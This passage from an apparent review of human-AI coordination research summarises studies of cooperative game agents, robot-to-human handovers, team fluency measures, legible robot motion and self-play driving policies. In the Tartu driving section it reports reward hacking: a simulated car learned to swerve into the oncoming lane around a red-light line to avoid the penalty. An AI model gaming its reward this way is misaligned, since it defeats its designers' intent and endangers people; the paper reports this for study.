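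Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested influence-based team steering, in which an agent tries to move the whole team towards a better way of working. They first train a collection of teams, with a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A network then learns to recognise which of these teams the current play resembles. It rates the play as

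Q = the sum, over all the teams, of (resemblance to the team × quality of the team)

and the agent earns a bonus in training when Q rises. Suppose there are two teams, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.4. If resemblance to the better team grows from 30 to 60 per cent, Q rises from 0.55 to 0.70.

Ten of their 30 participants played alone with the machine, and the other 20 played in pairs with it as the third member. The method scored significantly higher than both rivals in only two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In one, a single person and the machine had to complete a long chain of steps before earning anything. In the other, two people and the machine depended on one another for ingredients. Participants still trusted the machine less than their human teammates. The game waited for everyone to choose an action before moving on, so a slow or badly timed response did not hurt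 the team.

Yang and colleagues also tested their agent with people, in a game where the agent could see only the area around it, and report that it coordinated well with them. None of these studies included programs written by coding agents, so nobody has compared those programs with the specialised methods in games with people.

### Does an agent predict its partner implicitly?

An agent might learn to predict its partner without a separate partner model. Patrick Zhang and colleagues examined this in November 2026 with an agent that had practised with a varied population of partners in many randomly generated kitchens. Its network learned both to choose actions and to predict the next state of the whole game. That state includes the partner's position, although the training never made the partner's move a separate prediction target.

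In a study with 73 participants, people scored higher with this agent than with five others and rated it more adaptable. It had not trained in either of the two kitchens used in the study, while four of the other five agents had.

The researchers compared the partner's current position with its position in the next state the agent predicted, which showed whether the agent expected the partner to stay or to move in one of four directions. Its accuracy was well above chance for AI partners and above chance for people.

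A simple classifier could also use the network's internal activity to identify whether an AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent's behaviour varied with its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when the partner was skilled, apparently expecting the partner to add the next one. With a less skilled partner, it tended to finish filling another pot itself.

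When the researchers removed next-state prediction from training, cross-play scores fell. The classifier also could not detect a partner's skill when applied to a comparison agent trained only by self-play in varied kitchens. That agent lacked both the varied partners and the prediction task, so the comparison does not show which absence caused the failure. Patrick Zhang and colleagues' agent had to predict the next state, so it was not purely model-free, and its success does not show that trial and reward alone would teach an agent to predict people.

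## Timing, roles and readable movement in human-robot teams

In Overcooked, a cook puts an onion on the counter in one move, and it stays there until a partner picks it up. A robot handing a mechanic a screwdriver has to bring it to the right place at the right moment and let go only when the mechanic has hold of it.

### One handover, from reach to release

*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) divides a handover into an approach and a physical exchange. The exchange begins when the receiver touches the object and ends when the giver lets go.

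Before reaching out, the robot has to judge whether the mechanic is ready. People show they are ready by looking at the giver, turning towards them or holding out a hand. If the robot moves too soon, its arm gets in the way, and if it moves too late, the mechanic has to wait.

The robot also has to choose a grip that suits the mechanic's next job, such as holding the screwdriver by the shaft so that the handle is free. Ortenzi and colleagues cite evidence that people finish the next task sooner when the robot plans for it, because they don't have to turn the object round. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) tests handovers from a legged robot with an arm by having 12 participants use each object, such as a hammer or a ladle, as soon as they received it.

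When two people hand over an object, their hands usually meet about midway between them. A robot working with a mechanic can fit a smooth curve to the first part of the mechanic's reach to predict where and when the hand will stop. If the mechanic is lying under a car and can barely reach, the robot has to cover more of the distance.

Once the robot and the mechanic are both holding the screwdriver, the robot has to judge whether the mechanic's grip is firm. According to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), an exchange between two people lasts about half a second on average. The giver loosens their grip roughly in proportion to the weight the receiver takes. Suppose a robot grips with 2 newtons for every newton of weight it carries, plus 1 newton for safety. It holds a 4-newton tool with 9 newtons and loosens to 5 when the mechanic supports half the weight.

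Some earlier robots opened their hands after a slight upward pull, which an accidental knock could also produce. A classifier trained on the forces and torques in human handovers can better detect when to start letting go. The right speed of release also varies. In *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (2023), most pairs took longer when the object was heavier or the giver's vision was impaired. Ortenzi and colleagues conclude that the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing. The receiver can't control the timing if the robot lets go after a fixed delay.

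After the release, the robot has to work out who acts next. It might fetch another part, wait for the screwdriver to come back or stay out of the way.

### Measuring fluency

The roboticist Guy Hoffman proposed four measures of how well two partners' actions fit together. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, express them as shares of the total task time:

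- Human idle time: the person is waiting.
- Robot idle time: the robot is waiting.
- Concurrent activity: both are working at once.
- Functional delay: the time between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next, added up over the task. An action that starts before the previous one ends counts as a negative delay.

In a made-up 20-second cycle, the robot delivers a bracket from 0 to 5 s, and the person fits it from 6 to 12 s. The robot fetches a screwdriver from 10 to 14 s, and the person tightens the screws from 15 to 20 s. In a second version, the robot fetches the screwdriver from 7 to 11 s and holds it ready. The person takes it at 12 s and finishes at 17 s.

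| Measure | Robot fetches at 10 s | Robot fetches at 7 s |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 9 s (45%) | 6 s (35%) |
| Robot idle time | 11 s (55%) | 8 s (47%) |
| Concurrent activity | 2 s (10%) | 4 s (24%) |
| Functional delay | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 s (0%) | 1 − 5 + 1 = −3 s (−18%) |

The first version has no functional delay overall, even though the person waits for nearly half the cycle, because the robot's early start cancels out the two pauses before the person's actions. A single measure can therefore make a poorly timed team look good.

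People's sense of fluency is only loosely related to these measures. Hoffman showed people a simulated team and found that their fluency ratings were related to human idle time and functional delay, but not to robot idle time or concurrent activity. He suggested that viewers might see a person's waiting as a chance to rest.

Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot arm and about 50 online participants for each measure. Most ratings barely changed. The clearest effect was on fluency, which viewers rated higher when the partners spent more time working simultaneously and less time idle together. Viewers also rated the robot as less cooperative when its delays were longer. The differences between videos were often small, with human idle time ranging only from 73 to 86 per cent, and participants watched someone else wait rather than waiting themselves. The weak results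 therefore don't show that timing is unimportant to the person doing the work.

### Working out what the partner is doing

To fetch the screwdriver early, the robot has to know which job the person is on. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, write the robot's policy as an average over the person's possible intentions:

π(a | o) = the sum over z of π(a | o, z) · p(z | o)

Here o is what the robot observes, a is its action and z is the person's intention. In one task, the person builds a miniature chair and can first attach either the seat or the back, each of which needs its own bolts and screwdriver.

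Suppose the person reaches for the seat, and the robot now estimates an 80 per cent chance that they will attach it first. If fetching the right screwdriver early saves 4 seconds and fetching the wrong one wastes 6, acting now saves 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 seconds on average. At 50 per cent, acting now would lose 1 second on average, so the robot should wait for more evidence.

Some systems estimate a person's intention separately. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) uses the person's gaze and speech to identify the object they want. Ten people new to the system tried it, and many described the handover as smooth.

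Xu and colleagues instead trained two policies that map camera images directly to movement, without separately estimating what the person intends. One was π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its developers had already trained it on many kinds of object handling. The other learned only the assembly task. Both imitated 100 demonstrations in which one person did the assembly and another controlled the robot remotely. Like model-free learning, this form of imitation learning uses no explicit partner model.

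In ten test runs with a partner who had not appeared in the training data, π0.5 completed every step of the chair task and made almost no mistakes. The single-task policy succeeded in only one of the two assembly orders and so averaged 50 per cent, although its training data contained both equally. A policy can therefore learn to respond to a partner's choice without a separate intent model, but in this task 100 demonstrations were enough only for the model with broad earlier training. The choice was also easy to see, because a single image showed what the person was doing.

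### Swapping roles

People who know what job comes next may still disagree about how to share it. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) studied a task in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Some people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was placed, while others wanted to place all three first.

Human teams often train by swapping jobs, and Nikolaidis and Shah adapted this method for training a person and a robot together. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills. The robot counts what the person does after each robot action and uses the counts to update its estimate of how likely each next step is. For example, the robot might start with the equivalent of four earlier observations, in two of which the person placed another screw while the robot drilled. If the person then does so three times in a row,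 the estimate rises from 2/4 (50 per cent) to 5/7 (71 per cent).

In the rotation phase, the person drills and the robot places the screws. For every action a that the person takes in situation s, the robot increases that action's reward:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r

It then calculates a new policy from T and R. The robot learns what the person will do from the forward phase and what the person wants it to do from the rotation phase. The person also sees the job from the robot's side.

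In the experiment, 36 participants trained in a virtual workshop and then worked with a real industrial arm. One of the two methods compared was Sarsa(λ), a model-free method in which the person always placed the screws and scored each robot action as good, neutral or bad. The robot began with a policy that conflicted with the participant's stated preference.

| Average result | Cross-training | Scoring the robot |
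|---|---|---|
| Robot actions matching the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Both moving at once | 5.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Person idle | 7.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Robot idle | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |
| Trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time, out of 5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The time during which the person and robot were both moving rose by 71 per cent. The paper reports that the person's idle time fell by 41 per cent, but the fall calculated from its averages is 29 per cent. All the timings come from the 20 participants who wanted to place one screw while the robot drilled another.

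This is good evidence for the whole training procedure but not for the human model alone, because a demonstration of the preferred action contains more information than a score of "bad", and only the cross-training group practised the robot's job. *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied a related idea to all-robot teams. One person switched between controlling different robots in a game of hide-and-seek, and the robots also learned to predict their teammates' actions. In simulation, they succeeded 84 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for robots that chased the nearest opponent.

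### Movement that shows the robot's goal

The person also has to predict what the robot will do. If two cups stand close together, a robot's efficient reach towards one looks much like a reach towards the other until the hand is nearly there. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable movement, which people expect when they already know the goal, from legible movement, which lets them work out the goal early.

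They assume that an observer expects the robot to be efficient, and infers its goal much as a car can infer a pedestrian's destination. A possible goal G becomes less likely the more of a detour the movement so far would be:

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(now) − V_G(start)]) · P(G)

C is the cost of the movement so far, and V_G is the cost of the cheapest movement to G from a given position. The bracket is therefore the extra cost compared with going directly to G. Suppose the robot reaches efficiently for the right-hand cup, and halfway there its path would have an extra cost of 0.5 if the left-hand cup were the goal. An observer who initially thought both cups equally likely would now give the right-hand cup a 62 per cent chance. If the robot instead swings out to the right, the extra cost might be 0.2 for the right-hand cup and 1.7 for the left-hand one, so the movement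 is slightly less efficient but the chance rises to 82 per cent.

A legible planner chooses the path that makes the true goal most probable to an observer, on average over the path, with more weight on the early part. Without a limit, the planner would exaggerate the motion more and more, so Dragan and Srinivasa cap the path's cost. In an online experiment with 320 recruits, exaggeration helped people identify the goal up to a point, then stopped helping. In a follow-up, people who saw the most exaggerated path were more likely to suspect that the robot was heading for neither of the two objects.

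In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested legible movement on a real robot with 18 participants. The robot fetched a coloured cup for each tea order, and the participant collected the ingredients that went with that colour. Participants identified the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible than with predictable movement when the cups were close together, but there was no difference when they were far apart.

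Participants did not complete the whole order significantly faster, because some started earlier but then looked back to check their guess. Still, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible version. They also tended to rate it as more predictable, although most people in a follow-up study, who did not have to guess the goal, expected the direct path. People seem to judge a movement as natural if it makes their own job easier.

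Legibility depends on a model of what the observer expects, and that model can be wrong. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how a two-armed robot would reach for an object, each described a different movement. *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that both predicted where its partner's hand was going and moved in a way meant to show its own intention.

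### Why learned robots hand things over too early

Xu and colleagues' VLA robot could usually identify the tool the person needed, but it sometimes offered the tool before the person had reached for it. This happened because of how it learned to plan. From each set of images, the policy produces 16 small movements, which cover 1.6 seconds of the demonstrations. The robot carries out the first few and then takes new images.

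Suppose a demonstration image shows the person still working, half a second before the handover begins. The recorded movements after it are five steps of waiting and eleven of handing over. The policy therefore learns that a handover can follow an image in which the person isn't ready. If it carries out twelve steps before taking a new image, seven of them belong to the handover. Taking a new image after four steps avoids the error in this example, but not when the demonstration image comes only 0.2 seconds before the handover. More frequent images also make the movement less smooth.

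The researchers' remedy, which they call steering, finds the places where the robot usually waited in the demonstrations. While the robot is near one of them, the program generates 16 possible movement sequences, favours those that stay close to that place and gently pulls the arm back towards it. In a small test with a person who sat still for five minutes, the 12-step policy offered the tool too early seven times on average without steering and never with it. Steering also slowed the robot's response when the person did reach out, from 0.29 seconds to 0.40.

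Steering adds the designers' knowledge that, in teamwork, waiting is safer than guessing when the evidence is unclear. It does not model the partner.

Sixteen people then assembled a model radio with the robot, a job that included ten handovers and took over five minutes in the demonstrations. Everyone finished with both a four-step policy and a steered 12-step one. The steered version was faster and needed fewer resets, and 11 participants preferred it. But it made more small mistakes, such as having to regrasp a part, and bumped the person's hand an average of 0.5 times per assembly, compared with 0.06 for the four-step policy. Questionnaires on fluency, workload and usability showed no significant difference, so people's ratings again did not match the measured performance.

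These are strong results for policies that learned from 100 demonstrations, and they show that handovers and joint assembly don't always need a separate partner model. The study did not include a robot with such a model, so the results don't show whether one would help.

### Partners unlike those in the training data

Xu and colleagues tested their robot with 16 partners who were all new to it, and most had little experience with robots. This is better evidence than a test with the people who recorded the demonstrations. But the partners were 19 to 55 years old, came from a university campus and worked at the same kind of table as the demonstrators. An older person with a weak grip or a stiff shoulder might hold out a hand lower, later or less steadily. The researchers also noticed more false starts when the partner moved about, which suggests that a policy that works well with a still person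 could make mistakes with a restless one.

Other recent tests with physical robots are smaller or narrower. *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) used only simulated scenes to train a robot to take objects from people, then tested it with six household objects and four participants. *GIVE* (2026) adds explicit gesture information to π0.5 so that the robot keeps still until it sees an open palm. It was trained on 270 demonstrations, and its experiments include people with different physical characteristics who were not in the training data. Separate scores for the robot's response to the palm and the accuracy of the delivery help show whether an unfamiliar person's gesture or the position of their hand caused a failure.

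## Driving policies trained by self-play

Agents trained by self-play in Overcooked and Hanabi learned habits that confused unfamiliar partners. Self-play has also produced simulated cars that rarely crash. These cars train without recordings of human driving and do not explicitly forecast what other drivers will do. If they could merge and yield safely among people, that would be strong evidence that driving does not require an explicit model of people.

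### How a training run works

The designer supplies road maps and a simulator that represents vehicles as moving rectangles. Because it does not have to draw realistic images, the simulator can run far faster than real time. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The simulator places vehicles on a map and gives each one a destination.
2. Copies of one policy control all the vehicles. Each copy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the shape of the road, but not where the others are going.
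3. The simulator rewards each vehicle for reaching its destination and penalises it for crashing or leaving the road.
4. PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Swamy and colleagues tested, updates the policy, and every vehicle then drives with the new version.

At first the vehicles crash almost at once. As they improve, they begin to meet harder situations such as merges and crowded junctions.

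### GIGAFLOW

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) ran this process on a large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. A full training run simulates 1.6 billion km of driving, or about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that this costs less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 for the full run.

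The amount of training made a difference. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them merged reliably.

The reward has nine terms. Vehicles earn reward for reaching their goals, making progress and staying centred in the correct lane. They lose reward for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light, and they lose a small amount for each moment spent moving. The paper's main text also mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed definition covers only red lights.

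The simulator assigns each vehicle its own random weights for many of these terms at the start of a journey. A vehicle with a low weight on collisions drives aggressively, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it controls but not those of neighbouring vehicles, so it has to cope with drivers whose style it does not know in advance. The simulator also varies the vehicles' size and handling. A single network can therefore supply a varied population of partners, much as fictitious co-play does with separately trained agents.

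#### Benchmark results

The researchers tested one policy, without further training, on three driving benchmarks. CARLA has long routes with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded traffic. The policy beat the best earlier specialised system on each benchmark. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because the benchmark's vehicles swerved into the car or the scene began with a collision under way.

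CARLA was a weaker test of driving on unfamiliar roads, because GIGAFLOW's eight training maps were altered versions of CARLA maps. The nuPlan and Waymax tests also don't support the claim that the policy drove among human drivers. The other vehicles started from recorded positions, but were then controlled by versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules for keeping a safe gap behind the vehicle in front. The results show that the policy can drive among vehicles that aren't copies of itself, but not that it can coordinate with people.

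Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents. They compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States. But every other vehicle in the simulated traffic used the same policy, with its settings adjusted to favour safety, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the policy would perform among people.

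### Traffic that behaves differently

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested how a self-play policy drives in traffic it did not train with. They trained a policy for 100 billion steps with a simple reward for reaching the destination without crashing or leaving the road. They tested it in 1,000 recorded scenes chosen for their merges, turns and dense traffic, varying only the program that controlled the other vehicles.

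| Control of the other vehicles | At-fault collisions | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| IDM, a rule-based driver | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART, a network that imitates recorded drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% |

Replaying recorded traffic exaggerates the danger because the recorded drivers cannot brake for the car. The result with SMART is more informative because its vehicles react and drove more like people than those of the other traffic models in the study. The policy still caused about nine times as many collisions with SMART's vehicles as with copies of itself.

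Even with more training, the policy still collided with IDM traffic about ten times as often as with copies of itself, and its collisions with IDM traffic did not fall steadily. A more elaborate reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, made this gap larger.

Distelzweig and colleagues acknowledge that GIGAFLOW's random driving styles may make a policy more adaptable. They trained their own policy with random styles, and when set to a moderate style it still caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of the interactive scenes with IDM traffic. But it trained for only a tenth as many steps as GIGAFLOW's policy, so the result does not show how GIGAFLOW's policy would do in the same test.

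#### Adding a simple forecast

The researchers improved their self-play policy by combining it with a planner that models other drivers explicitly but crudely, assuming that everyone will keep a constant velocity. The planner first tries 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds. If none is acceptable, it simulates the eight actions to which the self-play policy assigns the highest probabilities, each for one second using the same forecast, and picks the best.

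This combination reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent with IDM traffic, from 4.6 to 2.3 per cent with SMART and from 21.2 to 11.5 per cent with replayed drivers. It also added rules about lanes and comfort, so the forecast may not explain the whole reduction. When the researchers simulated the policy's actions further ahead, performance in the interactive scenes declined. They attribute this to the assumption that other vehicles will not react to the car, the same assumption that made the planners in crowds freeze.

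### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, kept self-play but penalised the policy for driving unlike a person. Their method has two stages. They first train a network τ to copy human drivers, by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the actions the drivers took. This technique is called behavioural cloning. They then freeze the clone and train a new policy π by self-play, minimising

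loss = PPO loss + λ × average of D(τ ‖ π)

The average covers the situations that the policy gets into during training, and λ is 0.075. The penalty D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(τ ‖ π) = the sum over actions a of τ(a) × log[τ(a) / π(a)]

Suppose the clone would wait at a junction 80 per cent of the time and go 20 per cent of the time. A policy that waits only 10 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 1.36, which adds 0.10 to the loss. If it waits 70 per cent of the time, the divergence is only 0.03. The policy can still depart from the clone when that earns enough reward. It receives +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

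The clone is a black-box human model because it predicts a driver's next action from data. The finished policy does not use the clone on the road, but its training depends on this model of people.

#### Results with replayed traffic

Each self-play policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, with every other road user following its recorded path. They counted a collision as the fault of the policy's car if that car drove into a vehicle in front of it. A clean finish means the car reached its destination without any collision and without leaving the road.

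| Method and human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play, 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART), 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

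With 30 minutes of human driving data, the policy caused a third as many collisions as it did with none. It also caused fewer than a version of SMART trained on the full dataset. The at-fault collision rates for 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of data are too close to rank, given their margins of error.

With 30 minutes of human data, the policy had fewer collisions than with none, but it left the road more than twice as often, so its share of clean finishes barely changed. This may be an improvement if the car only clips the edge of the road, but not if there are people on the pavement.

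Most of the policy's performance came from self-play, as the 30-minute clone finished only 37 per cent of the scenes cleanly when it drove by itself. Training also used human data beyond those 30 minutes, because it took its roads, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes. When the researchers used only ten scenes, the policy with the 30-minute clone caused collisions in 14 per cent of tests.

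The collisions also seem to have been less severe with human data. In the version without it, 23 per cent of at-fault collisions changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph, compared with 2 per cent in a version with it. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the paper's figures for the version without human data conflict. The paper reports that 23 per cent of that version's collisions changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph and 62 per cent by more than 5 mph, which implies an average change of at least 2.4 metres per second, but it gives the average as 2.1.

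These figures differ widely from the result of Distelzweig and colleagues, whose self-play policy caused collisions in 9.5 per cent of randomly chosen scenes with replayed traffic. The two studies used different rewards and different rules for deciding fault, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

### SPACeR and a larger model of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues used a small clone that sees only what its own car can observe. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, used a much larger reference model, which had trained on recorded traffic and receives the state of the whole scene. For each vehicle at each moment, it estimates how likely a human driver would be to take each possible action. Their method, SPACeR, uses these estimates in the reward:

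reward = task reward + α × log(probability of the action in the reference model)

SPACeR also penalises the divergence between the policy and the reference model, but in the opposite direction, as D(π ‖ τ). The direction matters when people have more than one way of doing something. Suppose half of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that always goes left incurs a modest penalty in SPACeR but an infinite one in Cornelisse and colleagues' method, because the policy gives zero probability to passing on the right. SPACeR therefore leaves the policy freer to settle on just one of the ways people drive.

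The researchers wanted realistic traffic for testing other cars, so they measured how closely the simulated driving matched recordings. Plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766, where higher is more realistic. SPACeR's policy has only about 65,000 parameters and simulated traffic more than nine times as fast as the imitation models did. In the main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training. Cornelisse and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the reference model and how much from practising with recorded people.

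*TerraZero* (2026), another self-play system, by contrast uses no human demonstrations. It criticises an earlier self-play method for tying the policy to recorded behaviour instead of letting it explore further. That concern is reasonable where human driving is poor, but a car that finds a better way to drive still has to share the road with people who don't expect it to drive that way.

### What went wrong in Tartu

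A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia hopes to put a self-play policy on the city's roads. Their paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), describes two policies trained with GIGAFLOW's general approach, but on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each policy is about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. On the main set of CARLA routes, the policy that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW.

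Across three sets of CARLA routes, that policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as often as GIGAFLOW, so crashes were not the main reason for its low score. It lost far more points for breaking traffic rules, and it sometimes took a wrong turn or got stuck. In one kind of deadlock, it pulled out to pass a vehicle, met an oncoming one, and both stayed stopped.

#### Red lights and stop signs

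The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises any vehicle that touches the line. The policy learned to move into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and enter the junction without a penalty. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. It accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined. Most of the rest arose because CARLA defines violations differently and also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully in the junction when the light turns red.

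The policy had no incentive to stop at stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the designers did not penalise the policy for failing to stop. In 62 per cent of 117 violations, no other vehicle required the car to yield. In another 24 per cent, the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14 per cent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

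A further test shows that a policy can avoid collisions while following the wrong convention. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. Copies of the policy controlled both cars and never collided. But the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. When the researchers hid the line, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies were deciding who goes first by some means other than the traffic rule, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

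#### Pedestrians and cyclists

Pedestrians are particularly hard to model with self-play, because copies of a driving policy may not move like people on foot. GIGAFLOW uses the same policy for pedestrians as for cars, but gives them small bodies and lets them turn more tightly. In the Tartu work, the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and never reacted, and the reward had no term for how the car treated them.

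When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the Tartu policy stopped in 39 per cent of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of tests, passed behind them in 71 per cent and passed in front of them in 15 per cent. Passing behind a pedestrian may avoid a collision, but only if the person keeps walking. Prédhumeau and colleagues observed that some people hesitate or step back, which could put them in the car's path.

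Distelzweig and colleagues also replayed the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, so neither study shows how a car trained by self-play would negotiate with a pedestrian who responds to it.

### From perfect positions to camera images

Most self-play policies receive exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. GIGAFLOW adds some noise, but Sisask and colleagues assume perfect detection and call this a basic limitation. *Pictura* (2026) addresses this by drawing the simulated boxes and lanes as a simplified view from the car, which is fast enough for large-scale self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains from images, but replaces reinforcement learning with a method based on DAgger, in which the learner drives and an expert supplies the correct action for the situations the learner gets into.

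Companies are using self-play too. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a way to prepare the company's autonomous trucks for rare combinations of events, such as a driver hesitating on an on-ramp while another car drifts out of its lane.

### What the human recordings teach

Half an hour of human driving data might help a self-play policy choose the right conventions or teach it how people react. Cornelisse and colleagues' measurements suggest that the data also keeps the car from hurrying.

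During training, the reward for arriving loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of a tenth of a second. The policy without human data took 38 steps on average, which left the reward worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.68. The policy with human data took 64 steps, which left it worth 0.53. People do not usually drive as fast as they can to reach their destination. With the clone's influence, the car's average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 m, and its sideways distance from the driver's path fell from 2.4 to 1.3 m. The researchers' videos also show the car leaving larger gaps and waiting at junctions instead of cutting in.

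Some of this may reflect conventions. Recordings of ordinary driving contain many examples of people keeping to their lane and giving way, and a short sample could be enough to show which of a few equally workable habits people follow. That would explain why 30 hours of data reduced at-fault collisions no more than 30 minutes did. But unlike the Tartu team, the researchers did not measure how often the car gave way to the right vehicle, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

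There is less evidence that the policy learned how people react to it. The clone imitates one driver in each scene, so it can learn how that driver responded to others. The penalty applies to every copy of the policy in self-play, so it should also make the surrounding traffic respond more like people. But the replayed road users in the main test never reacted, so the test could not show any benefit from this. Policies trained against replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replay tests, fewer than any version with a clone. They did worse among their own copies, at 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, which suggests that a policy can do well in replay by learning to avoid vehicles that never respond.

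Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, using both replayed traffic, which doesn't react to the policy, and IDM vehicles, which do. Thirty minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent with replayed traffic, but only from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent with IDM. With three hours of data, the IDM figure was 3.6 per cent, almost the same as with none. If the human data had mainly taught the policy about reactions, the gain would probably have been larger with reactive traffic. This is weak evidence, because IDM is a poor substitute for a person.

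A policy trained without human data but with a penalty for hurrying would help separate these explanations. If it caused as few collisions as the version with 30 minutes of recordings, most of the benefit would come from a more human pace. Cornelisse and colleagues did not include such a policy in their comparison.

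## Whether a model-free agent learns a model of others anyway

Collision rates alone are not enough to tell whether a car trained by self-play predicts other drivers or has just learned movements that work with copies of itself. There are theoretical arguments both ways. Model-free learning seems poorly suited to settings where other agents are also learning, but there is a proof that any agent competent at enough different tasks, however it was trained, must have a predictive model of its environment.

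### Learning from partners who have since changed

Meulemans and colleagues object that model-free learning assumes a stationary environment, so an agent's past experience becomes outdated when other agents are also learning and changing their behavior.

A car might practise merging among drivers who slow down 80 per cent of the time when it edges over, and so learn to edge over more often. But the drivers also learn that the car retreats if they hold their speed, and soon they slow down only 30 per cent of the time. The car keeps edging over until it has failed often enough to change its policy, and by then the drivers may have changed again. A car that forecast how their behaviour was changing could have adjusted sooner.

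The objection has less force against a policy that remembers the encounter so far. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a study from the same group at Google, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, and its policy could read the whole game so far. A standard model-free method was enough to teach the agents to cooperate. The agents learned to defect instead when they were told which opponent they faced, or when they were trained only against another learner.

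Weis and colleagues conclude that training against varied opponents forced the policy to identify each opponent from its moves and adapt during the game. Adapting also made the policy exploitable, because a new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive player learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. The result comes from one game with two possible actions and no human players, but it shows that a model-free method can produce a policy that responds to changing behaviour if the policy has a memory and its training partners vary.

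### Predicting someone who is predicting you

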